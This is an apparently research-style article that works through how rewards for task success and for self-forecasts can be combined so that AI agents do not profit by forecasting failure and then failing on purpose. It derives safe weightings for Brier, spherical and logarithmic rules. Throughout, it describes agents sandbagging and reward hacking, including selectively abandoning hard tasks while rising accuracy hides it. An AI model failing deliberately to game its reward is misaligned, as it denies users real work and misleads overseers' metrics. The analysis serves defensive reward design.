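# Combining task rewards and forecast rewards so that AI agents do not gain by failing on purpose

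## How can an agent gain by predicting failure and then failing?

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task through a series of its own steps, such as reading files, running searches, writing code and handing in a result. Developers often also want an estimate of how likely the result is to be right. A self-forecasting agent attempts a task and states a forecast, q, which is the probability (from 0 to 1) that its attempt will succeed.

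When training rewards an agent both for succeeding at a task and for accurately forecasting whether it will succeed, the agent can make its forecast come true through its own work. It can rarely guarantee success at a hard task, but it can nearly always fail on purpose. If it predicts certain failure and then fails, its forecast is perfect, so a large enough forecast reward can give the agent more total reward for failing than for trying.

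### Training on graded tasks

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer. Most successful training of these models uses reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can grade. The model makes several attempts at a task, and a checker compares each answer with a known solution, usually giving a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The training algorithm then adjusts the model to produce more outputs like those that scored well. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They drew 32 responses to each question and counted an answer as right only if it matched the reference answer exactly.

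A reward of this kind gives a lucky guess the same score as a well-founded answer. Suppose the model's best guess has a one-in-ten chance of being right. Guessing scores 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" scores 0 because the checker marks it as not correct. Guessing therefore scores higher on average whenever the chance of being right is above zero, and a confident tone does not lower the score. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares the models to students facing a difficult exam question and reports the same incentive in the great majority of popular benchmarks. One example is SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three quarters wrong, yet its accuracy was slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because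 it often declined to answer.

Damani's group also measured how success-only training affected stated confidence. After training, the model answered 63% of HotpotQA questions correctly, but almost all its stated probabilities were between 0.9 and 1. The average gap between confidence and success on that dataset still narrowed from 0.53 to 0.37, as the model got more answers right. On six datasets outside the training, the gap widened from 0.40 to 0.46. The common criticism that success-only training damages a model's confidence estimates therefore holds for unfamiliar tasks, though the model was still very overconfident on familiar ones.

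In medicine, law or finance, a model that reports 95% certainty but is right half the time gives its users no reason to seek a second opinion, as MIT's article *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"* explains. For agents that work on longer jobs, good forecasts would also save money and labour, because developers could stop runs that are likely to fail, or accept likely successes automatically and send doubtful ones to a human reviewer. Present forecasts are a poor basis for these decisions. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models judge software fixes written by agents built on the same model, over 100 tasks. Gemini 3 Pro gave its fixes a 77% chance of working on average, but 22% worked. GPT-5.2-Codex gave its fixes a 73% chance, and 35% worked. Across all the models and methods in the study, 62% of the estimates on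 failing tasks put the chance of success at 70% or higher.

Teaching models to decline when unsure would help a little, but a refusal gives the user less information than a stated probability. How sure a model should be before it answers depends on how much harm an error would do, and Kalai and colleagues point out that a made-up acronym does less harm than a made-up elevator capacity. If the model states a probability, each user can choose the cut-off.

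### Calibration is not accuracy

A forecaster is well calibrated when its stated probabilities match how often tasks succeed. For example, tasks that it gives a 0.7 probability of success succeed about 70% of the time. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups the forecasts into bins (often ten) and averages the gaps between each bin's average forecast and its share of successes. Accuracy, by contrast, is the share of tasks that the agent gets right.

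An agent can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless if it always fails and always forecasts a success probability of 0. An agent that succeeds on 60% of its tasks and forecasts 0.6 for every task also has a calibration error of zero, but its forecasts don't help distinguish its successes from its failures.

Statisticians consider calibration alone too weak a standard. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) pairs it with sharpness, meaning how concentrated the forecasts are, and describes the aim of forecasting as the greatest sharpness that calibration allows. The agent that says 0.6 every time falls short on sharpness, but the agent that always fails can forecast 0, which is as sharp as a forecast can be and always right. This aim is sound for weather forecasters because they can't sharpen a forecast by changing the weather. An agent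 that controls its own results, however, can meet the aim perfectly by predicting failure and then failing every time.

### Proper scoring rules

To train or pay a forecaster, one needs a scoring rule, which turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. A rule is proper if the forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability it really holds, and strictly proper if every other statement does worse. Damani and colleagues give three standard examples, all written as penalties, so that lower is better:

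| Rule | Penalty after a success | Penalty after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Brier | (1 − q)² | q² |
| Logarithmic | −ln q | −ln(1 − q) |
| Spherical | −q / √(q² + (1 − q)²) | −(1 − q) / √(q² + (1 − q)²) |

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0, so it never exceeds 1. The logarithmic penalty has no upper limit and is infinite if an agent forecasts 0 and then succeeds. The spherical rule ranges from −1 at best to 0 at worst. Public forecasting tournaments use such rules. Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic one, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025).

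Suppose the success probability p, the actual chance that the checker will mark the attempt as a success, is 0.6. Under the Brier score, an agent that forecasts 0.6 incurs a penalty of 0.16 if it succeeds and 0.36 if it fails, which averages 0.24. Forecasting 0.8 would raise the average penalty to 0.28, and forecasting 0.5 would raise it to 0.25, so the agent does best by forecasting truthfully. Some other natural-looking penalties don't have this property. If the penalty were the gap between forecast and outcome instead of the square of that gap, the average penalty would be 0.48 for a truthful forecast of 0.6 and only 0.40 for a forecast of 1.

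With a little algebra the average Brier penalty splits into two parts:

average penalty = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first part comes from misstating the probability and is zero when q equals p. The second comes from the uncertainty of the task itself. It is largest when p is 1/2 and zero when success or failure is certain. The forecast does not affect this second part as long as p stays fixed.

### When the forecaster also does the work

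Ordinary forecasting theory assumes that p stays fixed. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, trace an explicit statement of this assumption to a 1956 paper by McCarthy, which stipulates that neither the forecaster nor whoever pays for the forecast can influence the event. They note that most later work assumes the same.

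The guarantee of honest forecasting weakens when a forecast can influence the outcome. Chan (2022) showed in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* that strictly proper rules can then reward forecasters for manipulating the event. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) describe a newspaper whose AI system predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers act on the prediction, and forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each make themselves true, so all three are honest. Under the Brier score, the expected penalty is 0.24 for the 60% forecast and 0.09 for each of the others, so the forecaster does better by steering the bank towards a 10% or 90% chance of a run.

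The newspaper's system affects the event only through its readers' actions. A self-forecasting agent influences p far more directly because it produces the output that the checker grades. It can lower p to zero by submitting a blank page.

Now suppose that training rewards forecasts alone, through a Brier penalty. An honest attempt means trying as well as one can and forecasting the resulting success probability truthfully. If that probability is 0.6, the average penalty is 0.24, as before. An agent that forecasts 0 and hands in a blank page receives no penalty, and its forecast is also truthful. Certain success, correctly forecast, would also bring no penalty, but the agent cannot achieve it on a task where its best work succeeds six times in ten. The logarithmic and spherical rules create the same incentive. Under the logarithmic rule, the penalty is about 0.67 for the honest attempt and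 0 for the blank page. Under the spherical rule, the figures are about −0.72 and −1, and lower is again better. The incentive matters in practice, since a model that Damani's group trained on the Brier penalty alone ended with an accuracy of zero.

### What "deliberate" means here

An agent fails deliberately when it produces an output that the checker will mark as failed, although it could have made a better attempt. The output may be a blank, a wrong answer or a refusal. Tan, Lin and colleagues call this behaviour "confidence reward hacking" in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), and they include refusals wherever the grading treats them as wrong.

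The word "deliberate" describes what the reward favours and does not imply a conscious plan, which reinforcement learning doesn't need. Among the many attempts a model makes in training, a few will happen to be empty or careless and have a forecast near 0. If those attempts receive more reward than the serious ones, training makes them more common, whether or not the model's chain of thought mentions failing.

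An agent can give a low forecast without misbehaving. If it works as hard as it can on a task with p = 0.1 and forecasts 0.1, it has done what its developers wanted: the user knows to check the result, and one time in ten the result is good. An agent that forecasts 0 and hands in nothing gives up that one-in-ten chance of success. The two are hard to tell apart on a single failed task, because each gives a low forecast and fails. Over many tasks, a developer can distinguish them because the honest agent sometimes succeeds after a low forecast. The developer can also compare the agent's success rate with that of the same model when it is rewarded only for success.

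### Paying for both at once

The obvious repair is to put the reward for success back in. Count success as 1 and failure as 0, call that outcome a, and subtract the Brier penalty multiplied by a calibration weight w:

reward = a − w(q − a)²

Damani and colleagues used this reward with w = 1. On HotpotQA, their model was nearly as accurate as the version rewarded only for success (62.1% against 63.0%), while its calibration error fell from 0.37 to 0.03. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026), a study of agents that use tools, used w = 1/3 to leave a wider margin between the rewards for right and wrong answers.

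A developer has reason to raise the weight w, because a small weight gives the agent little to gain from accurate forecasts. A forecast that is off by 0.3 lowers the average reward by only 0.09w, while turning a failure into a success adds a full 1. But a larger weight also lowers the average reward for every uncertain attempt. At p = 0.6, an honest attempt earns 0.6 − 0.24w on average, which is 0.36 when w = 1 and −0.12 when w = 3. Deliberate failure with a forecast of 0 earns exactly 0 at every weight. To maximize its reward, the agent should therefore try the task when w = 1 and fail on purpose when w = 3. The developer needs to know how large w can be, and how hard the task can be, before deliberate failure earns more than an honest attempt.

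## At what weighting does deliberate failure beat an honest attempt?

Under the reward a − w(q − a)², the answer depends on the calibration weight w and on the difficulty of the task. An agent with success probability p earns 1 − w(1 − q)² if it succeeds and −wq² if it fails. On average it earns

p[1 − w(1 − q)²] − (1 − p)wq²

The terms containing w add up to w times the average Brier penalty, which equals (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The average reward is therefore also

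p − w(q − p)² − w·p(1 − p)

The forecast q appears only in the middle term, and the agent removes that term by forecasting q = p. This gives the average reward for an honest attempt, or its honest value for short:

V(p) = p − w·p(1 − p)

An agent that predicts 0 and fails earns exactly 0, so deliberate failure wins when V(p) is negative. Dividing p − w·p(1 − p) < 0 by p, which is positive if the agent has any chance at all, gives 1 < w(1 − p), or

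p < 1 − 1/w

The right-hand side is the failure threshold. When w is 1 or less, the threshold is zero or negative, so no task falls below it. When w is above 1, there is always a range of hard tasks on which failing earns more reward than trying.

| Weight w | p = 0.1 | p = 0.3 | p = 0.6 | p = 0.9 | Failure threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.055 | 0.195 | 0.48 | 0.855 | none |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.81 | none |
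| 2 | −0.08 | −0.12 | 0.12 | 0.72 | 0.5 |
| 4 | −0.26 | −0.54 | −0.36 | 0.54 | 0.75 |

The entries are honest values, and where an entry is negative, the agent would do better to fail on purpose. Suppose w = 2 and p = 0.3. If the agent forecasts 0.3 and succeeds, it receives only 0.02, because the penalty for its low forecast cancels almost all of the reward for success. If it fails, it loses 0.18. It succeeds 30% of the time, so its average reward is −0.12.

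Forbidding a forecast of exactly 0 does little to deter deliberate failure. If the lowest permitted forecast is 0.05, an agent that fails on purpose at w = 2 gets a reward of −0.005, compared with −0.12 for an honest attempt. Tan and colleagues used a scale in their experiments whose lowest value was about 0.005, which makes the penalty negligible.

When a question has a fixed answer, any given answer is simply right or wrong, so p needs explaining. Damani and colleagues treat p as the probability for a predictor with limited information and computing power. It therefore depends on what the model knows and changes as the model learns.

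### Equal weighting gives the right incentive, but a weak one

At w = 1 the honest value simplifies to p − p(1 − p) = p². This is never below zero and always rises with p, so the agent does best by trying as hard as it can. On hard tasks, though, it gains very little. At p = 0.1 an honest attempt is worth 0.01, a tenth of what it would earn if the developer rewarded success alone. If the effort were equivalent to a loss of more than 0.01 in reward, the agent would again do better by failing. Improving p from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.03 to the average reward, while improving it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.17.

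The weakness also shows up in the value of success after a forecast, D(q), which is how much more the agent earns for succeeding than for failing once its forecast q is fixed. Under the Brier penalty,

D(q) = [1 − w(1 − q)²] − [−wq²] = 1 − w + 2wq

When w = 1, an agent that has forecast certain failure (q = 0) receives the same reward whether it succeeds or fails. *The Confidence Dichotomy* avoids this tie by using a smaller weight, w = 1/3, so that the reward for success exceeds the reward for failure by at least 2/3, whatever the forecast.

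In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) independently derived the same expression by asking how the average reward changes when accuracy improves slightly and the forecast stays fixed. At w = 1, a model that always fails and always forecasts 0 gets no more reward for a slightly better success rate. They therefore advise giving success strictly more weight than calibration, which means w below 1, and they trained with w = 0.5. In three runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 43% to 69% and the Brier score improved from 0.27 to 0.22. The forecasts in those runs came from a small linear readout of the model's internal state, so the results don't show how the reward affects confidence that a model states in words.

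Some papers write the weighting in a way that makes the boundary hard to spot. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a survey, multiplies the success reward by α and the forecast score by 1 − α. Dividing through by α gives w = (1 − α)/α, so w is above 1 whenever α is below one half. A developer who chose α = 0.25 to encourage good forecasts would be using w = 3, and deliberate failure would earn more than an honest attempt on every task with p below 2/3. The survey correctly proves that truthful forecasting earns the most for every α below 1, but the proof holds p fixed, so it doesn't show whether the agent would gain by lowering p.

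### When no task is very hard

A developer can safely use a weight above 1 if every task is easy enough. Suppose the agent's success probability is at least m on each of them. Deliberate failure never wins if m is at or above the failure threshold, 1 − 1/w, which rearranges to

w ≤ 1/(1 − m)

If the agent can succeed at least half the time on every task, any weight up to 2 is safe. The limit rises to 5 if it can succeed at least 80% of the time, and to 10 at 90%. At the limit, the agent earns the same on its hardest task whether it tries or fails on purpose, so a developer would want to stay somewhat below it.

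The bound depends on the hardest task, not on the average probability of success. If half the tasks in a training set have p = 0.3 and half have p = 0.9, the average is 0.6, which would permit a weight of 2.5 if every task had that probability. But at w = 2 the agent already gains by failing on the tasks with p = 0.3.

Real training sets often have a very low m. Tan's group trained a 3-billion-parameter model for success alone on a version of HotpotQA with some of the source paragraphs missing. It answered 21% of the hardest group of questions correctly. The lowest success probability in that group can't exceed this average, so the largest safe weight for that model was at most about 1.27. Damani's group trained on mathematics problems that another model, with 8 billion parameters, had solved between 0% and 70% of the time. A model of similar ability would have almost no chance on some of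 these, so the largest safe weight would fall to roughly w = 1.

The developer could remove hard tasks until m is high enough, but the agent would then get no practice on them. The estimate of m is also uncertain, since 32 attempts at a task with a true success probability of 0.5 give a measured rate with a standard error of about 0.09. And m has to hold from the start of training, when the model is usually weakest.

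### The theorem of Damani and colleagues

Without any assumption about difficulty, w = 1 is the largest safe weight under the Brier penalty. Damani and colleagues proved a theorem about their reward, which uses this weight. In the theorem, each answer the model could give has its own probability of being right.

- **Calibration incentive:** whichever answer the model gives, its average reward is highest when it forecasts that answer's true probability.
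- **Correctness incentive:** among answers with truthful forecasts, the average reward is highest for the one most likely to be right.

A blank page is one of the possible answers, with a probability of zero, so the second property rules out deliberate failure too.

The calibration incentive follows from the middle term of the average reward, −w(q − p)², which is zero only for a truthful forecast. For the correctness incentive, compare an answer that has probability p with a less likely one that has probability p′. Subtracting their honest values and factoring gives

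V(p) − V(p′) = (p − p′)[1 − w + w(p + p′)]

The first factor is positive. When w is at most 1, the bracket is also positive, so the answer more likely to be right earns more. When w is above 1, the bracket is negative if p + p′ is less than 1 − 1/w, and the answer less likely to be right then earns more. Setting p′ to 0 in this condition gives the failure threshold. At w = 3, for example, an answer with a 0.3 chance of being right earns −0.33 on average, and one with a 0.2 chance earns −0.28. A model choosing between them would earn more by giving the second answer, and more still by handing in nothing.

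Damani's group proved the result for proper scoring rules in general. Their printed proof has a slip in its last line, so it is worth deriving the result again. Write S₁(q) for the penalty after a success and S₀(q) for the penalty after a failure. The honest value is

V(p) = p − w[p·S₁(p) + (1 − p)·S₀(p)]

When p rises slightly, two things change: the agent succeeds more often, and its truthful forecast moves up. The movement of the forecast has no first-order effect on the average penalty, because a truthful forecast already minimizes that penalty, and the slope at a minimum is zero. Only the first change matters, which leaves

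V′(p) = 1 − w[S₁(p) − S₀(p)]

So the honest value never falls as p rises if and only if w[S₁(p) − S₀(p)] is at most 1 for every p. For the Brier penalty, S₁(p) − S₀(p) is (1 − p)² − p², or 1 − 2p. This is largest at p = 0, where it equals 1, so the condition is w ≤ 1. Other scoring rules have different limits. Under the logarithmic rule, no positive w meets the condition for every p, because the penalty is unbounded.

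The original notation multiplies the success reward by λ and leaves the penalty unscaled, so w = 1/λ and the condition becomes S₁(p) − S₀(p) ≤ λ. This condition is correct, but the last line of the printed derivative gives the slope as S₁(p) − S₀(p), which omits λ and reverses the sign. Under the Brier penalty, that slope would mean an agent loses reward by improving once p is above one half, which contradicts the theorem. The second-to-last line has the right terms, so the error doesn't affect the result.

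The theorem identifies the behaviour with the highest average reward, but it does not guarantee that training will find that behaviour. The System 1 survey lists limited data, imperfect optimization and limited model capacity among the reasons a model trained on this reward may still be poorly calibrated.

### Failing only some of the time

An agent can also fail on purpose in only some runs. Tan and colleagues describe this mixed strategy for an agent whose best effort succeeds with probability p. The agent picks a target success rate r below p. It answers properly with probability r/p and writes gibberish the rest of the time, so it succeeds with probability (r/p) × p = r. It truthfully forecasts r, and its average reward is V(r) instead of V(p).

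With this strategy, the agent can obtain the honest value of any success probability below its own. If V is higher at some lower probability, the agent gains the difference by doing worse on purpose. A reward is therefore safe only if V never falls as p rises, which is the condition in the theorem.

Trying half the time turns out to be a poor compromise. For an agent with p = 0.6:

| Strategy | Forecast | Reward at w = 2 | Reward at w = 4 |
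|---|---|---|---|
| Full effort | 0.6 | 0.12 | −0.36 |
| Proper answer half the time | 0.3 | −0.12 | −0.54 |
| Total failure | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The half-hearted strategy earns the least at both weights because V is convex, meaning its graph curves upwards. Between any two points on such a curve, the highest value is at one of the ends. Here the ends are r = 0 and r = p, so the best choice is either total failure or full effort. Tan and colleagues show that the honest value is convex under proper scoring rules in general.

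More intuitively, an agent that forecasts 0.3 on every run ignores its knowledge of whether it has just written gibberish. It could forecast 0.6 after a serious attempt and 0 after gibberish. Its reward would then be an average of V(0.6) and 0, which beats the single forecast by w·r(p − r), or 0.18 at w = 2. But an average of two numbers can't exceed the larger one, so the agent does at least as well by always choosing whichever option earns more.

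Convexity also means that a small reduction in effort can lower the reward even when failing completely would raise it. At w = 2, the honest value falls from 0 at p = 0 to −0.125 at p = 0.25, then climbs back to 0 at p = 0.5. If an agent with p = 0.3 reduces its effort so that p drops to 0.28, its reward falls from −0.120 to −0.123. If it fails completely, its reward rises to 0. In general, the low point is at (w − 1)/(2w), half the failure threshold. Tan's group calls the reward "non-hackable" above that low point, but this holds only if the agent's alternatives are also success probabilities above it. An agent that can fail completely by handing in a blank page earns more reward from an honest attempt only when p exceeds the full threshold, which is 0.5 in this case.

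An agent can also decide separately for each task whether to fail on purpose. In the earlier training set, half the tasks have p = 0.3 and half have p = 0.9. With w = 2, honest attempts at every task earn 0.30 on average and get 60% of tasks right. Failing every hard task and trying every easy one earns 0.36 on average but gets only 45% right. If the model's accuracy was 40% when training began, the developer would see an improvement and might not notice that the model had given up on half the tasks. Tan and colleagues warn of this case, in which rising total accuracy during training hides the failures.

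### Partial credit

All these results assume that the checker marks an attempt as either a full success or a full failure. Tan and colleagues make the same assumption and leave partial credit to future work. Many training rewards, however, give partial credit. In *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026), for instance, a judge model checks an answer against a list of criteria one at a time. The reward keeps partial credit because group-relative training learns from differences between attempts, and a pass-or-fail mark would erase many of them.

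Let the grade x be any number from 0 to 1, and let q now be a forecast of the grade. The natural extension of the combined reward is x − w(q − x)². If the grade has mean μ and variance σ², the average reward is

μ − w(q − μ)² − wσ²

The best forecast is the mean score μ, and an honest attempt is worth μ − wσ², where σ² is the variance of the score and w is the weight on the forecast reward. With only two outcomes, the success probability p determines both the mean and the variance, which is p(1 − p). When outcomes are graded, two approaches can have similar means but very different variances, and the agent can earn more by picking the more predictable one.

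Suppose a coding agent's grade is the share of tests that its program passes. A simple patch will certainly pass half of them. A thorough rewrite has a 60% chance of passing them all and otherwise passes none. The rewrite has the higher average grade, 0.6 against 0.5. At w = 1, though, the patch's expected reward is 0.5 and the rewrite's is 0.6 − 0.24 = 0.36. At w = 0.5 the patch is still ahead, by 0.5 to 0.48. The rewrite has the higher expected reward only when w is below about 0.42.

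No positive weight is safe for every such choice. If the rewrite had a 51% chance of full marks, it would still be better on average, but the agent would prefer it only if w were below about 0.04. The theorem's correctness incentive therefore does not carry over to graded outcomes. A developer who cares about reliability might accept the patch, but one who chose the grades to measure how useful the work is would want the rewrite.

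A weaker guarantee still holds. For grades between 0 and 1, the variance is at most μ(1 − μ), so at w = 1 the honest value is at least μ². The agent therefore can't gain by handing in worthless work, but it can gain by choosing safe, mediocre work over work that would be better on average.

To restore the full guarantee, the developer can replace the squared gap between forecast and grade with a blend of the two Brier penalties, weighted by the grade: x(1 − q)² + (1 − x)q². The average penalty then depends only on the mean grade μ, as if μ were a success probability, so any w up to 1 is safe again. In the coding example at w = 1, the rewrite still earns 0.36, but the patch now earns 0.25. *LoVeC* (2025), a method for training models to attach a confidence score to each statement in a long answer, applies the logarithmic rule to factual accuracy graded from 0 to 10, using a cross-entropy penalty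 that blends its two parts in the same way. The drawback is that blending penalizes even a perfect forecast of a middling grade. With the blended Brier penalty, an agent that correctly predicts half marks still loses 0.25w.

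## Which scoring rules keep an honest attempt the better choice?

The condition in Damani and colleagues' theorem, w[S₁(p) − S₀(p)] ≤ 1, must hold at every success probability p. If the scoring rule is proper, a developer only needs to check that an agent that has forecast certain failure earns at least as much by succeeding as by failing. If so, deliberate failure never earns more than an honest attempt, however hard the task. Otherwise, deliberate failure earns more on tasks that are hard enough.

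To state the test exactly, write f(q) for the total reward after a success with forecast q, and g(q) for the total reward after a failure. With the reward used so far, f(q) = 1 − w·S₁(q) and g(q) = −w·S₀(q). The difference f(q) − g(q) is D(q), the value of success after a forecast. The test is

D(0) ≥ 0, or equivalently f(0) ≥ g(0)

### Why one comparison is enough

The test comes from the first theorem of Tan and colleagues, which covers any smooth f and g, so the payment for success may itself depend on the forecast. They ask for three properties:

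- Interpretability: as the forecast rises, the reward for a success never falls and the reward for a failure never rises.
- Proper scoring: at every p, a truthful forecast has the best average reward.
- Best effort: the honest value V(p) never falls as p rises.

These are the weak versions, which allow ties. The strict versions require the rewards and the honest value to actually rise or fall, and the truthful forecast to be the only best one. A reward for success alone has all three weak properties because the forecast does not affect it. Such a reward gives a model no reason to report its true probability, so a developer who wants useful forecasts needs the strict versions.

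The proof starts from proper scoring. An agent with success probability p that forecasts q earns p·f(q) + (1 − p)·g(q) on average. The truthful forecast is the best one, so the slope of this average with respect to q must be zero at q = p:

p·f′(p) + (1 − p)·g′(p) = 0

This holds for every p, so a single function s(q) determines both slopes:

f′(q) = (1 − q)·s(q) and g′(q) = −q·s(q)

We call s(q) the rule's sensitivity. With these slopes, the average reward changes at the rate (p − q)·s(q) as the forecast q increases. If s were negative around some value, an agent whose true probability p lay there would gain by moving its forecast away from p, and the rule would not be proper. So s(q) is never negative, and therefore f never falls and g never rises as q increases. Interpretability thus follows from proper scoring, as Tan and colleagues also show.

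Now subtract the two slopes:

D′(q) = f′(q) − g′(q) = s(q) ≥ 0

The value of success, D(q), never falls as the forecast q rises, so it is lowest at q = 0. The slope of the honest value is V′(p) = D(p), by the same argument as in the derivation of Damani's condition. If D(0) is at least zero, D is at least zero everywhere and V never falls. If D(0) is negative, D is also negative for p just above zero, so V falls over that range and an agent whose p lies in it earns more by failing on purpose.

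Models usually state confidence in whole percentages, so they may be unable to report p exactly. Tan and colleagues prove that if s(q) is never negative, one of the two permitted values on either side of p is still a best forecast. The test then applies at the lowest permitted forecast instead of at 0.

### The test applied to common rules

With success worth 1 and a weighted penalty, D(0) = 1 − w[S₁(0) − S₀(0)]. The largest safe weight is therefore

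w = 1/[S₁(0) − S₀(0)]

The bracket is the penalty for succeeding after a forecast of 0 minus the penalty for failing after the same forecast. It is 1 − 0 = 1 for the Brier rule and 0 − (−1) = 1 for the spherical rule, so both are safe up to w = 1. It is infinite for the logarithmic rule, so no positive weight is safe.

| Rule | Largest safe weight | Failure threshold at w = 1 | Failure threshold at w = 2 |
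|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 1 | none | 0.5 |
| Spherical | 1 | none | 0.571 |
| Logarithmic | none | 0.648 | 0.849 |
| Logarithmic, forecasts kept between 0.01 and 0.99 | 0.218 | 0.642 | 0.844 |

The spherical threshold takes a little more work than the Brier one. The average penalty for a truthful forecast is −√(p² + (1 − p)²), so an honest attempt is worth p + w√(p² + (1 − p)²). Deliberate failure with a forecast of 0 earns w, because a perfect forecast has a penalty of −1. Setting the two equal and squaring gives a threshold of

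p = 2w(w − 1)/(2w² − 1)

which is 4/7 at w = 2. The Brier and spherical rules share a safe limit, but once a developer exceeds it, the spherical rule makes failure worthwhile on a slightly wider range of tasks.

Under the logarithmic rule, an honest attempt has an expected reward of p − w·H(p), where H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) is the entropy of the outcome, a measure of its uncertainty. Deliberate failure earns 0. At w = 1, the two rewards are equal when p ≈ 0.648, so an agent that can succeed at a task 60% of the time would earn more on average by failing it every time.

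But the threshold drops quickly as the weight falls. It is about 0.31 at w = 0.5, 0.05 at w = 0.25 and 0.0001 at w = 0.1. For small weights it is close to e^(1 − 1/w), where e is the base of natural logarithms. Below about w = 0.1, the only tasks affected are ones the agent would almost never complete. Tan and colleagues also consider deliberate failure unlikely in practice at such weights.

For the logarithmic rule at w = 1, the paper's appendix gives a cut-off of about 0.269, but this is the point where the value of an honest attempt is lowest, not the threshold below which failing on purpose is the better choice.

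### Clipping the logarithmic rule

A developer can make the logarithmic rule safe by limiting how extreme a forecast may be. Let ε be the lowest permitted forecast and 1 − ε the highest. The test at ε is

D(ε) = 1 − w ln((1 − ε)/ε) ≥ 0

so the weight is safe if

w ≤ 1/ln((1 − ε)/ε)

For ε = 0.01 the limit is 1/ln 99, or about 0.218. An agent whose true probability of success, p, is below ε does best by forecasting ε. Its average reward then rises with p at the constant rate D(ε), so it has no reason to fail on purpose even on the hardest tasks. Tan and colleagues tested w = 1/ln 202, about 0.188, just inside the limit for their lowest forecast of 1/202.

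A wider range of forecasts requires a smaller weight. The weight's upper limit is about 0.455 for ε = 0.1 and 0.145 for ε = 0.001. The developer also loses information about probabilities near 0 and 1. With ε = 0.01, an agent with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success gives the same forecast as one with a one-in-a-hundred chance.

Even with its small weight, the clipped logarithmic rule is stricter than the Brier rule for forecasts near 0 and 1. A small forecasting error δ lowers the average reward by about ½·s(p)·δ², so a rule is stricter where its sensitivity s is higher. For the Brier rule, s(q) is 2w at every forecast. For the logarithmic rule, it is w/(q(1 − q)), which is largest near 0 and 1. At its weight limit of 0.218, the clipped rule has a sensitivity of 0.87 at q = 0.5, compared with 2 for Brier at w = 1. Its sensitivity exceeds Brier's only below about 0.12 and above about 0.88.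 The clipped rule therefore suits a developer who needs to tell 95% from 99%, but it is a poor choice if most decisions depend on whether the chance is 40% or 60%.

A floor on forecasts also works for the Brier rule, but with a much larger drawback. At w = 2, D(q) reaches zero at q = 0.25, so this weight would be safe if the agent could never forecast below 0.25. That floor would remove most of the forecasts that warn a user about a doubtful result.

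### Passing the comparison without being proper

The proof needs the rule to be proper. The absolute gap between forecast and outcome is not a proper penalty, because the best forecast is 0 when p is below one half and 1 when p is above it. Yet after a forecast of 0, the penalty is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, as under Brier, so the comparison at zero gives the same limit of w = 1.

At w = 1, the agent's best strategy earns 2p − 1 on tasks with p above one half and 0 on all others. It never gains by failing, so the payment meets that narrow requirement. But the agent also never gains by trying when p is below one half, and its forecasts show only whether p is above or below one half. Tan and colleagues raise the same objection to an earlier proposal, which rewards a model for a small absolute gap between its confidence and a smoothed measure of its accuracy. They say this reward isn't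 proper, so the model need not become well calibrated.

### Building safe rules from the option to abstain

A developer can also construct safe rules without starting from a standard penalty. Kalai and colleagues propose telling a model in advance how a question will be scored. For a threshold t, a correct answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and an error earns −t/(1 − t). If t = 0.75, an error costs 3 points. A model that answers with success probability p earns on average

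p − (1 − p)·t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

which is positive exactly when p is above t. So the model should answer when its chance of being right exceeds the threshold, and otherwise abstain.

This scoring covers one threshold at a time. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) turns it into a scoring rule for forecasts. The model always answers and states a forecast q. For each threshold t, the scorer treats the response as an answer if q is at least t and as an abstention otherwise. The reward is the average score over all thresholds.

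Tan and colleagues prove in their second theorem that such an average has the three weak properties for any non-negative weighting of the thresholds, provided the average reward for success is finite. A truthful forecast leads to the right decision at every threshold, so no other forecast can do better on average. With the right decision at threshold t, the model earns the larger of 0 and (p − t)/(1 − t), which never falls as p rises, so the average over thresholds never falls either. The strict versions also hold if every threshold carries some weight.

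Take the simplest case, with all thresholds from 0 to 1 weighted equally. A success earns 1 at every threshold up to q, which averages to

f(q) = q

A failure costs t/(1 − t) at every threshold up to q. Adding these costs up gives

g(q) = q + ln(1 − q)

A group led by Sean Wu proposed this rule in 2026, and Tan and colleagues call it the Brier-log hybrid. Its value of success is D(q) = −ln(1 − q), which is 0 at q = 0 and positive everywhere else, so the rule passes the test.

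Jiayun Wu's group also weighted the thresholds equally but got a different rule, because they first rescaled the scores to 1 for a correct answer, 2t − 1 for abstaining and −1 for an error. Averaged over thresholds, a success then earns

q + (q − q²) = 2q − q²

where the first term comes from the thresholds at which the response counts as an answer and the second from those at which it counts as an abstention. A failure earns −q + (q − q²) = −q². These are exactly the payments of the Brier reward at w = 1, since 1 − (1 − q)² = 2q − q².

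| Forecast | Brier, w = 1: success | Brier, w = 1: failure | Hybrid: success | Hybrid: failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.19 | −0.01 | 0.10 | −0.005 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.50 | −0.19 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.90 | −1.40 |
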